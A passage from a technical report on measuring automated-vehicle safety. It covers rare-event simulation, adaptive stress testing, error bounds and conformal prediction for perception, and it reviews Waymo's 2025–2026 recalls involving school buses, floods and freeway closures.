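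*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to cars that change lanes in front of an automated vehicle. The best q would contain only crashes, in the same proportions as on the road. Building it requires knowing p, so testers have to guess which situations lead to crashes.

### A confident underestimate

Suppose the street with the van has a second hazard that the tester hasn't thought of. In 1 of every 100,000 passes, the van's door swings open into the lane, and the car hits it half the time. This raises the true failure probability from 2 in a million to 7 in a million.

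The tester's q still makes pedestrians step out in half of the passes and leaves everything else as it is in traffic. Doors therefore open in only about 1 in 200,000 simulated passes. In 38,000 passes, there is a 91 percent chance that the car never hits a door. The tester then reports 2 in a million, plus or minus 10 percent, but the true rate is three and a half times as high. In most of the remaining cases the car hits one door. That crash has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the estimate to about 55 in a million. The method is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a figure that is much too low.

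In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved that this can happen without warning. In their example, a random quantity follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the quantity is either very high or very low. The tester samples only around the high failure region. If failure means above 4 or below −3, the estimate settles near 3 in 100,000, but the true probability is about 44 times higher. The usual diagnostic, the spread of the weighted results, looks fine because every sample lands near the region the tester already knew about.

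As a remedy, they propose training a neural network to learn the boundary of the failure region, then adjusting it so that it never labels a failure as safe. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the larger, learned region, which gives an upper bound on p. The bound holds only if every situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is plausible when the only variables are how close another car cuts in and how hard it brakes. It is much harder to defend for a street scene with hundreds of variables, where a pedestrian two metres nearer may be easier to see.

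Subset simulation reaches rare crashes in stages instead. It needs a continuous measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, which *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used. Suppose that the time to collision falls below two seconds in 1 in 100 runs, that it falls below half a second in 1 in 100 of those, and that 1 in 100 of those ends in a crash. The probability of a crash is then one in a million, and each of the three factors is far easier to measure than their product. To get enough runs at each stage, the algorithm makes small changes to the dangerous runs it already has. If those runs all involve pedestrians, small changes may never produce a run involving a van door, so subset simulation can underestimate the crash probability in the same way.

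*From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry engineers said they already use similar techniques. They named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### Searching for failures

Many test teams would rather have examples of crashes than a probability, because engineers can fix problems they can reproduce. Adaptive stress testing finds such examples by using reinforcement learning to train a second program to make the car crash in the most likely way it can find.

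In the truck study, this adversary adds an error at every time step to the planner's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Its reward for each error is the logarithm of that error's probability, so likely errors bring a higher reward than unlikely ones. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the two vehicles. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of errors cause a collision.

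After training, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. Warner and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to produce samples resembling its training data. They repeatedly kept the most dangerous 30 percent of its error sequences and retrained it on those. It caused only 9 collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were far more probable under the assumed noise. Braking at the truck's limit could not have prevented four of the nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

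None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash. The 94.6 percent figure measures the adversary's skill, and a better adversary would raise it without making the truck any more dangerous. In principle, a tester could estimate the probability of a crash by weighting each collision by its likelihood ratio. But the adversary tended to repeat one pattern of errors (mode collapse), and a sampler that finds only one kind of failure produces the confident underestimate described above.

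The assumed noise also limits the search. The researchers model sensor error as a bell curve that widens with distance, and treat it as the largest error a sensor system may have under its specification. This model doesn't cover a truck that fails to detect the other vehicle at all. So if a search finds nothing, there may be no failures, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. The method does give engineers a description of the failures it finds. The researchers grouped 300 of the collisions into three typical error sequences, and found that errors in distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors.

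### Dense reinforcement learning and the curse of rarity

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan made the best-known attempt to estimate probabilities for whole stretches of traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built a simulation whose cars behave like human drivers in recorded traffic, then trained some of those cars to be dangerous at chosen moments.

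Importance sampling becomes unstable over long drives because the likelihood ratio of a run is the product of the ratios at every time step. Over a hundred steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a product of about 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so a few runs dominate the average. Feng and colleagues kept the ratio at 1 for most of the drive by leaving nearly all behaviour natural. At each critical moment, a neural network set only the probability that the most threatening car would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

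Training that network was difficult because in most moments of driving nothing can go wrong, and those moments add only noise to the learning signal. Feng and colleagues deleted the uncritical moments and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, training skipped 99.78 percent of the time steps. The network's reward was higher when the resulting crash estimate varied less. They also found that if the network learned from data generated by its own current behaviour, the crash rate in the test environment rose during training but the final estimate was too low, so they collected training data with a separate, fixed behaviour.

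| Test | Plain Monte Carlo tests | Tests with dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

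These counts assume a margin of error of 30 percent, and a margin of 10 percent would take nine times as many tests. The figure of 25 million plain tests was calculated with the same kind of formula as 384/p, and nobody ran those tests. On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles.

The speed-up is a large gain in computing efficiency over plain sampling in the group's own simulator, but it does not show that the simulator is accurate. Feng and colleagues assume that results there represent the real world because the simulated drivers' behaviour comes entirely from recorded driving. The simulator varies the road layout and the other vehicles, but leaves out weather, road works and much else.

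A year later, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) described the underlying problem in general terms. It defines rarity as r = −log₁₀ P(B), where B is the set of safety-critical events, so events with a probability of one in a million have a rarity of 6. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that a learning signal computed from all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one computed from the critical events alone, or at least a million times when r = 6.

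The curse of rarity affects a car's training as much as its testing, and it gets worse as cars improve, because a better car meets fewer critical events to learn from. Liu and Feng add that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios, which restricts many methods to short scenes with few vehicles. They also warn that inaccurate simulations can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

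### Newer simulators

The Michigan group's later work moved from highways to whole urban environments. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that generates such environments, in which Autoware crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site, and got 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The ratio fell more because the estimate of the human rate was higher than because Autoware crashed less often.

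The assessment has two parts. A competency test, similar to a driving exam, covers 14 set situations, and a statistical test estimates the crash rate in free traffic. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of cases, but often waited several seconds longer than needed after someone used a crosswalk. The free-traffic test uncovered faults that nobody had listed beforehand, including unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

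*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a safeguard against missed hazards in these tests. The threatening car's behaviour is a weighted mixture of natural driving and deliberately dangerous moves. The natural share keeps the likelihood ratios from becoming extremely large when the tester's idea of danger is wrong. The van example had the same safeguard, since half of its passes were natural, but it still missed the door nine times out of ten.

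Autoware is also an easy test for a method designed to measure rare events. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, plain Monte Carlo would need about 128,000 simulated miles, a modest amount of computing. And if a car crashes a thousand times as often as people do, a simulator that is wrong by a factor of two will still show that it is less safe than a human driver. An error that size could reverse the conclusion for a car near or below the human rate.

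Several developers now use learned world models, neural networks that generate the car's next camera images from its past images and actions. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses such a model to simulate how the camera view responds to the actions of end-to-end driving software, which needs realistic images rather than a list of object positions. Internal testers reported qualitative improvements on the road in software trained this way, but this evidence is thin.

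*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in the world model and in real cars. The two rankings agreed for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The sign is negative presumably because a higher simulation score goes with fewer faults on the road. With only six versions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 in size, so the agreement could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. A correct ranking would help engineers choose between two releases, but they couldn't use it to estimate how often either one crashes.

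Ordinary parts of a simulator can also distort results. Bench2Drive is a widely used set of 220 simulated routes for testing end-to-end driving systems. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the benchmark's controller steers towards the next target point by itself, overriding the model under test. Some of the steering that the benchmark scores therefore comes from the controller rather than the model.

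### From the simulator to the road

All these methods estimate the failure probability under the simulator's distribution of traffic. Regulators need the probability on the road, and no accepted bound relates the two for very rare events.

A standard way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let S be the distribution of everything that happens in a simulated mile and R the same for a real mile. Since a crash is one such event,

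p(road) ≤ p(simulator) + TV(R, S)

If the simulator gives 1 crash in 100 million miles and differs from the road by a total variation distance of 1 percent, the bound on the real crash rate is slightly more than 1 crash in 100 miles. That bound is useless, even though a distance of 1 percent would be remarkably good. At a distance of one in a million, the bound is still about 100 times the simulated rate. It falls to 2 crashes in 100 million miles only when the distance is about 1 in 100 million.

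Checking that the distance is so small requires the road test that simulation was meant to replace. If the simulator lacks one kind of event that happens on the road once in 100 million miles, that event alone brings the distance to its limit. A tester would have to drive 300 million real miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once.

Total variation is a harsh measure, because it also counts differences that have nothing to do with crashes, such as the colours of parked cars. A more forgiving bound uses ratios. If no sequence of events that leads to a crash is more than c times as common on the road as in the simulator, then

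p(road) ≤ c · p(simulator)

and with c = 2 the true rate is at most double the simulated one. That would be good enough for most decisions. But c has to hold for the rarest sequences, about which there are hardly any data, and a single dangerous event missing from the simulator makes it infinite. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings of human driving often contain only typical behaviour. A model of other drivers built from such recordings has to extrapolate in exactly the situations that matter most.

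Published checks of simulation realism mostly cover common events. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares the distributions of time to collision, acceleration and relative speed in simulated and recorded traffic, using 1,715 moving vehicles in six-second scenes. This comparison can show that simulated drivers brake about as hard as real ones, but with 1,715 vehicles it will almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in a million encounters. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises other studies for reporting failure rates with no evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes.

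The closest comparison with real crashes is in the Mcity study. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times per million miles from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's. This is much better evidence than a histogram of braking, but it is weaker than it looks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the simulated drivers' error rates to crash statistics, and a model tuned to a crash rate should reproduce it. The comparison also covers only people driving among people, and a driverless car may get into different situations or provoke different reactions.

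A stronger check would compare a driverless fleet's crash rate, as predicted in simulation, with the fleet's actual record. None of the studies above does this. Waymo drives enough miles to make the check practical for ordinary crashes. At the rate the IIHS researchers found, 15 million miles a month would produce about 19 police-reportable crashes, so a few months of driving would be enough to reveal that a simulator was wrong by a factor of two. Checking predicted death rates this way would take as long as the road test.

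Such a comparison would also have to include the car's perception, which some simulations leave out. The *TeraSim* experiment gave Autoware's planner the true positions of all surrounding objects and state of the traffic lights. Its crash rate therefore excludes any crash caused by the cameras failing to detect a pedestrian.

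## Bounding how often learned perception errs

A planner can only react to the perception system's output, so anyone assessing the car needs to know how often that output is wrong. An assessor with a trained network and a set of labelled test scenes wants an upper bound on the network's error probability that holds with a stated confidence.

The first step is to define which errors matter. In the van example, a delay of 0.75 seconds used up the safety margin, but the same delay in detecting someone on the far pavement would change nothing. Misjudging a pedestrian's distance can be as bad as missing them, because the car may brake too late if the network places them at 30 metres instead of 20. A workable definition of an error could be failing to report a pedestrian near the car's path for 0.75 seconds, or getting their distance wrong by more than two metres.

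### Testing on held-out data

Held-out data are examples that the developers kept out of training. If these examples are drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, the zero-failure test for road miles applies unchanged. The network must handle about 3/p examples without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is at most p. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, that is about 30 million examples. A single error raises the requirement to 47 million.

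If the network makes k errors, the same reasoning as for k deaths gives an upper limit on p, called the exact binomial bound. With 200 errors in 10,000 examples, this bound is about 2.2 percent, close to the observed error rate of 2 percent.

Many proofs use Hoeffding's inequality instead, because it gives a simple formula. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For the same 200 errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3.2 percent, which is tolerable, but it is impractical for very rare errors. Even if no errors are observed, getting the square root down to 1 in 10 million takes 150 trillion examples, 5 million times as many as the exact bound needs. This is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a 50 percent error rate would produce, and rare errors vary far less.

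A company that drives 15 million miles a month could perhaps record 30 million examples, but labelling them is harder. As Taylor, Picón and Dhakal point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), nothing shows that an object has been missed while the car is driving. A person or a better sensor has to establish what was there. At one minute per example, labelling them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. The labels also have to be more reliable than the network. If 1 label in 100,000 is wrong, even a perfect network will appear to make about 300 errors, and somebody has to check each one.

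A test set also becomes less useful the more often engineers use it. If they try 100 versions of a network on the same data and keep one that made no errors, the number of examples they need rises from 30 million to 76 million, because one of the 100 may have avoided errors by chance. If they retrain the network on the errors they found, the set is no longer held out.

### Frames and encounters

A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 30 million frames in 833 hours, about five weeks for one car driving day and night. Those frames don't meet the requirement, because successive frames are not independent. If the network mistakes a crouching man in a grey coat for a bin, the next frame will show almost the same coat, light and posture, and the network will probably make the same mistake.

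Suppose each pedestrian stays in view for four seconds, or 40 frames. Thirty million frames then contain 750,000 pedestrians. If the network gets all the frames of an encounter right or all of them wrong, 30 million frames without an error show only that it misses fewer than 4 pedestrians in a million. That bound is 40 times weaker than it would be if the frames were independent. Encounters can also depend on each other. A thousand pedestrians at one crossing on a sunny afternoon provide less evidence than a thousand spread over a year and a whole city.

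The danger also depends on whether errors fall on consecutive frames. Suppose a network misses the pedestrian behind the van in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the car will hit the pedestrian if the network misses the first eight frames. If errors are independent from frame to frame, that happens once in 10²⁴ encounters. If all the errors fall on one pedestrian in 1,000, the car hits one pedestrian in 1,000. Real networks fall somewhere between these two rates, and an assessor has to count failures over whole encounters to find out where.

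A limit of one error per 10 million encounters is not excessively strict. If a car had one such encounter per mile and each error killed one person, there would be 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the American rate. Most errors would not kill anyone, but the assessor also needs evidence of what share would.

### What learning theory adds

Generalisation theory tries to bound a network's error from its performance on the training data. This would let developers train on everything they have. The difficulty is that a large network can memorise its training examples, so a low training error proves nothing by itself. The theory therefore adds a penalty for the network's flexibility:

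true error ≤ training error + penalty

The classical penalty uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can fit under every possible assignment of labels. If the VC dimension is d and there are n training examples, the penalty is roughly √(d/n), leaving out constants and a logarithm. For common neural networks, d grows at least about as fast as the number of weights. A network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training images gets a penalty of about 14, or 1,400 percent. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) describe VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or intractable.

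PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") penalise how much the data changed the network instead of how many weights it has. Before training, the developers choose a probability distribution P over possible weights. Training turns this into another distribution, Q, and the bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from Q. With confidence 1 − δ,

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

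where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. A network with millions of weights can get a small penalty if training hardly moved them. In practice, training a large network moves them a long way.

For this reason, PAC-Bayes bounds were long useless for anything but simple tasks. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had an early success with handwritten digits in 2017, and in 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound close to the measured error on the same task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best error bound in García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor's *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) is 74 percent, compared with a 90 percent error rate for guessing. That network had only about 10,000 weights, and much deeper ones gave vacuous bounds. Developers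 can tighten the bound by using part of the data to choose P, but García-Pérez and colleagues observe that on harder tasks this becomes equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data, with extra complexity.

The best recent bounds openly use additional or held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler model whose error they can bound, then measure on unlabelled images how often the real network disagrees with it. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, divide the training data into five parts and train a network without one of them. They classify each image in the held-out part from the most similar training images, comparing images by their values in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds three measured quantities, each with a margin for chance: how often this simple classifier errs, how often it disagrees with the network, and how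 often that network disagrees with the final network, which is trained on all five parts.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the space of images into regions and count the examples in each. With well-chosen regions, they report an error bound of 30 percent for a large network whose measured error is 20 percent. Bazinet and colleagues list bounds of this kind as vacuous, so the result needs independent confirmation.

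| Task | Source of the bound | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | 2.5% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |
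| ImageNet (1,000 categories), network trained on other data | Göring and colleagues | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet | Than and Phan | 20% | 30% |

This is fast progress for a field whose bounds used to exceed 100 percent, but an ordinary test still gives a tighter bound. A network that errs on 4.3 percent of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a true error rate below 4.7 percent by the exact binomial bound, compared with 12.4 percent in the table. The 12.4 percent figure is also more than a million times the error rate that a car's assessor wants to certify.

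Better theory cannot remove the need for data without assumptions about where errors can occur. Suppose one network never errs and another errs only on a kind of scene that makes up 1 in 10 million. A sample of 10 million scenes has a 37 percent chance of including none of that kind. The two networks' results are then identical, so a method that certifies the first will wrongly certify the second. To keep that risk below 5 percent, any such method needs about 30 million samples, as the simple test does. The alternatives are to justify an extra assumption or to analyse the network's calculations directly.

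### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, unlike these bounds, doesn't try to show that errors are rare. It puts a margin around each estimate, wide enough to contain the truth in a chosen share of cases. The planner can then keep clear of everywhere the pedestrian might be. In the "split" version, which Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, the steps are as follows:

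1. Train the network, and collect n fresh labelled examples for calibration.
2. Give each example a score for how wrong the network is. For distance, this can be the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth.
3. Choose a miscoverage rate a, the share of future cases in which the truth may lie outside the margin.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Call it q.
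5. For each new estimate d, report the interval from d − q to d + q.

Suppose the calibration data are 99 encounters with pedestrians, with one randomly chosen frame from each, and a is 10 percent. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 metres, a pedestrian whom the network places at 20 metres gets an interval from 18.6 to 21.4 metres. The planner should use the shorter distance, which leaves the car in the van example more than 6 metres to spare, since it needs 12 metres to stop.

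The probability that the interval contains the truth is its coverage, here at least 90 percent. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, and step 4 sets q so that at least a share 1 − a of those positions fall at or below q. The proof holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, but a bad network produces wider intervals.

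The number of calibration cases limits how small a can be. At 1 percent, the position in the example is 99, so q is the largest error in the data. At half a percent it is 99.5, which rounds up to 100, and there is no hundredth score. The only interval with guaranteed coverage is then infinitely wide. For a finite one, (n + 1)(1 − a) must be no greater than n, which means

n ≥ 1/a − 1

A miscoverage rate of 1 in 10 million therefore requires at least 9,999,999 calibration cases. The largest error among them sets the margin for every pedestrian, so one bad label could widen that margin to 50 metres.

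This is a third of what the held-out test requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With independent cases and the smallest permitted n, there is a 37 percent chance that the set they did collect gives a margin that fails more often than 1 time in 10 million. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 30 million cases, as many as the held-out test.

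Exchangeability fails for data that a single car records one after another, for the same reason that frames are not independent. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a method designed for such sequences. After each step, it updates a working miscoverage rate,

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + λ(a − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the last interval and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. Each failure lowers the working rate, which tends to widen the intervals that follow. The long-run share of failures then approaches a, even if conditions change. With λ = 0.01 and a starting rate of 10 percent, the share is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the target after an hour at ten steps a second. All the failures could still fall in the few seconds when a child runs into the road. The method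 also has to find out the truth after each step, and the car can't do that for a pedestrian it never noticed.

### Average coverage and rare groups

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Conditional coverage, which holds for each kind of case separately, would be more useful to the planner, because coverage for a rare group can be far below the average.

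Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair (an invented figure) and that the intervals cover 99.9 percent of pedestrians. The guarantee still holds if the intervals cover every walking pedestrian but only half of the wheelchair users. This imbalance is plausible because wheelchair users have a different outline and the network has probably trained on few of them. Its distance errors for them may be much larger than the errors that determined q. With a looser target of 90 percent, the intervals could fail for every wheelchair user and average coverage would hardly change.

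Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that if a method guarantees coverage at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must be infinitely wide on average. This is because the calibration data almost never contain the exact scene in front of the car, and without further assumptions the truth in an unseen scene could be anything.

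In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues asked only for coverage of every group that makes up at least a share s of all cases. To limit miscoverage in each group to a rate a, a developer can run the ordinary method with an overall miscoverage rate of a × s. Even if all the failures fall on one group, they make up at most a share a of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method free of assumptions can do much better. For 90 percent coverage of every group as large as 1 in 500, the overall rate is 0.02 percent, which takes at least 4,999 calibration cases and gives everyone the wide intervals that the hardest group needs. Limiting miscoverage in each of these groups to 1 in 10 million takes about 5 billion cases.

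If developers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate each one separately. The guarantee then holds within each group, and the intervals for walking pedestrians stay narrow. But each group needs 1/a − 1 cases of its own. Nine wheelchair users are enough for a finite interval at 90 percent, but the largest of the nine errors would set its width, which would change a lot with a different nine. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, developers need 10 million encounters with wheelchair users, and more if they also want a guarantee for wheelchair users at night or in rain.

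The car must also recognise which group an object belongs to. Ries and colleagues compute a set of classes that probably contains the right one, then use the widest margin of any class in the set. Another remedy, scaling, divides each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty before calibration, so the intervals are wider for distant or half-hidden objects and narrower for clear ones. Scaling often makes coverage more even, but it still guarantees only average coverage.

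Ries and colleagues tested these ideas on the boxes that a detector draws around objects in three sets of driving images. They allowed a miscoverage rate of 10 percent for each of a box's four coordinates. These failures could add up to 40 percent, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box was 60 percent. Measured coverage was between 69 and 75 percent. On KITTI, a set recorded in Germany, scaling raised the average overlap between the true box and the enlarged one from 75 to 80 percent, while coverage fell from 75 to 72 percent, still above the guarantee.

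Raising coverage reduces precision. In the version that also allowed for uncertainty about the class, halving the miscoverage rate raised coverage on KITTI from 76 to 88 percent and reduced the overlap from 77 to 70 percent. Calibrating each class separately made the intervals somewhat more efficient but hardly changed overall coverage. The published coverage figures weight each class by its frequency, so they can't show whether the rarest classes were well covered, and Ries and colleagues warn that the margins for such classes may be unstable.

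### Objects missing from the list

A pedestrian has a distance interval only if they are on the object list. Most conformal methods for detection calibrate the boxes that a detector reports, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians can still have 90 percent coverage on the rest.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) predicts where the objects around a robot will be, and counts a missing prediction as an infinite error. It calibrates on whole trajectories instead of single frames, so one failure anywhere in an encounter counts against the whole encounter. The planner therefore gets the guarantee it needs, one that covers whole encounters, though it is still an average over them. If perception loses the pedestrian in 1 encounter out of 1,000, any miscoverage rate well below that makes q infinite. The pedestrian could then be anywhere on the map, and a car that strictly followed this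 bound would never move.

Developers can also calibrate the misses themselves. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold τ. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. Conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ a

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected share missed in a new image is at most a.

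Taylor and colleagues applied this to YOLOv8x, an off-the-shelf detector, and allowed it to miss 20 percent of objects. They tested it on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25 percent of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each condition kept the share missed between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Calibrating on night images restored the 20 percent limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector failed to find 11 to 18 percent of objects at any threshold, so no calibration could have certified a limit below that.

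These numbers are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which combine cameras with lidar and radar, track objects over time and use networks trained for driving. Their miss rate is presumably far lower. But with any detector, calibration can reduce misses by allowing more false alarms, and it cannot recover an object that the network doesn't detect at all.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user choose λ, the number of false alarms that avoiding one miss is worth. The car should then keep every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1 percent. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which they estimated from ordinary American driving images. In fog, 17 percent of the boxes near that cut-off were real objects, so the rule discarded some that it should have kept. Separate calibration for fog would help, but the car would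 have to detect fog, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not do so reliably.

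## Recognising situations the system was not prepared for

A detector calibrated in clear weather keeps its guaranteed miss rate only in clear weather. The car therefore has to detect distribution shift, a change to conditions outside the range in which its developers trained and tested it. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, into flooded roads and into closed freeway lanes. These failures look like distribution shift, but in some cases the car had detected the hazard and still responded incorrectly.

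### School buses

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars, though it had already installed the corrected version on all of them by 17 November.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The features already existed, but the fault appeared only with this release. This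 is the best-documented cause in Waymo's record, although it is the company's own account. It can be read as a shift inside the car, since the planner was receiving different predictions about unchanged streets.

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault but no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report, and in one case a student was still in the road.

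In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to check whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and NHTSA keeps the total incident count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

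The word "most" is hard to interpret without the count. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the fix. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, the monthly rate would have fallen by roughly 70 percent. The fix could have removed most of the danger and still left a fault that sends cars past children.

In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report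 by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has yet to determine the probable cause. The reason for the agent's wrong answer is not on record. Better detection of unfamiliar scenes would not have helped, because the car had already asked the right question.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the software didn't stop the car. The software may have had a rule against stopping on fast roads, but that is a guess.

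As a temporary fix, Waymo kept its cars from driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. A month later, videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

The freeway failures began in the same month, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo says the software did not recognise the signs in Phoenix. For the Bay Area cars, it says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.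 The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but the filing does not show how many cars had each.

Twelve of the 13 entries are from just two days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so an assessor can't treat their failures as independent events.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June, updated them, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. But from 1 October, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Kelety reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, so there were either two such incidents or one with a disputed date.

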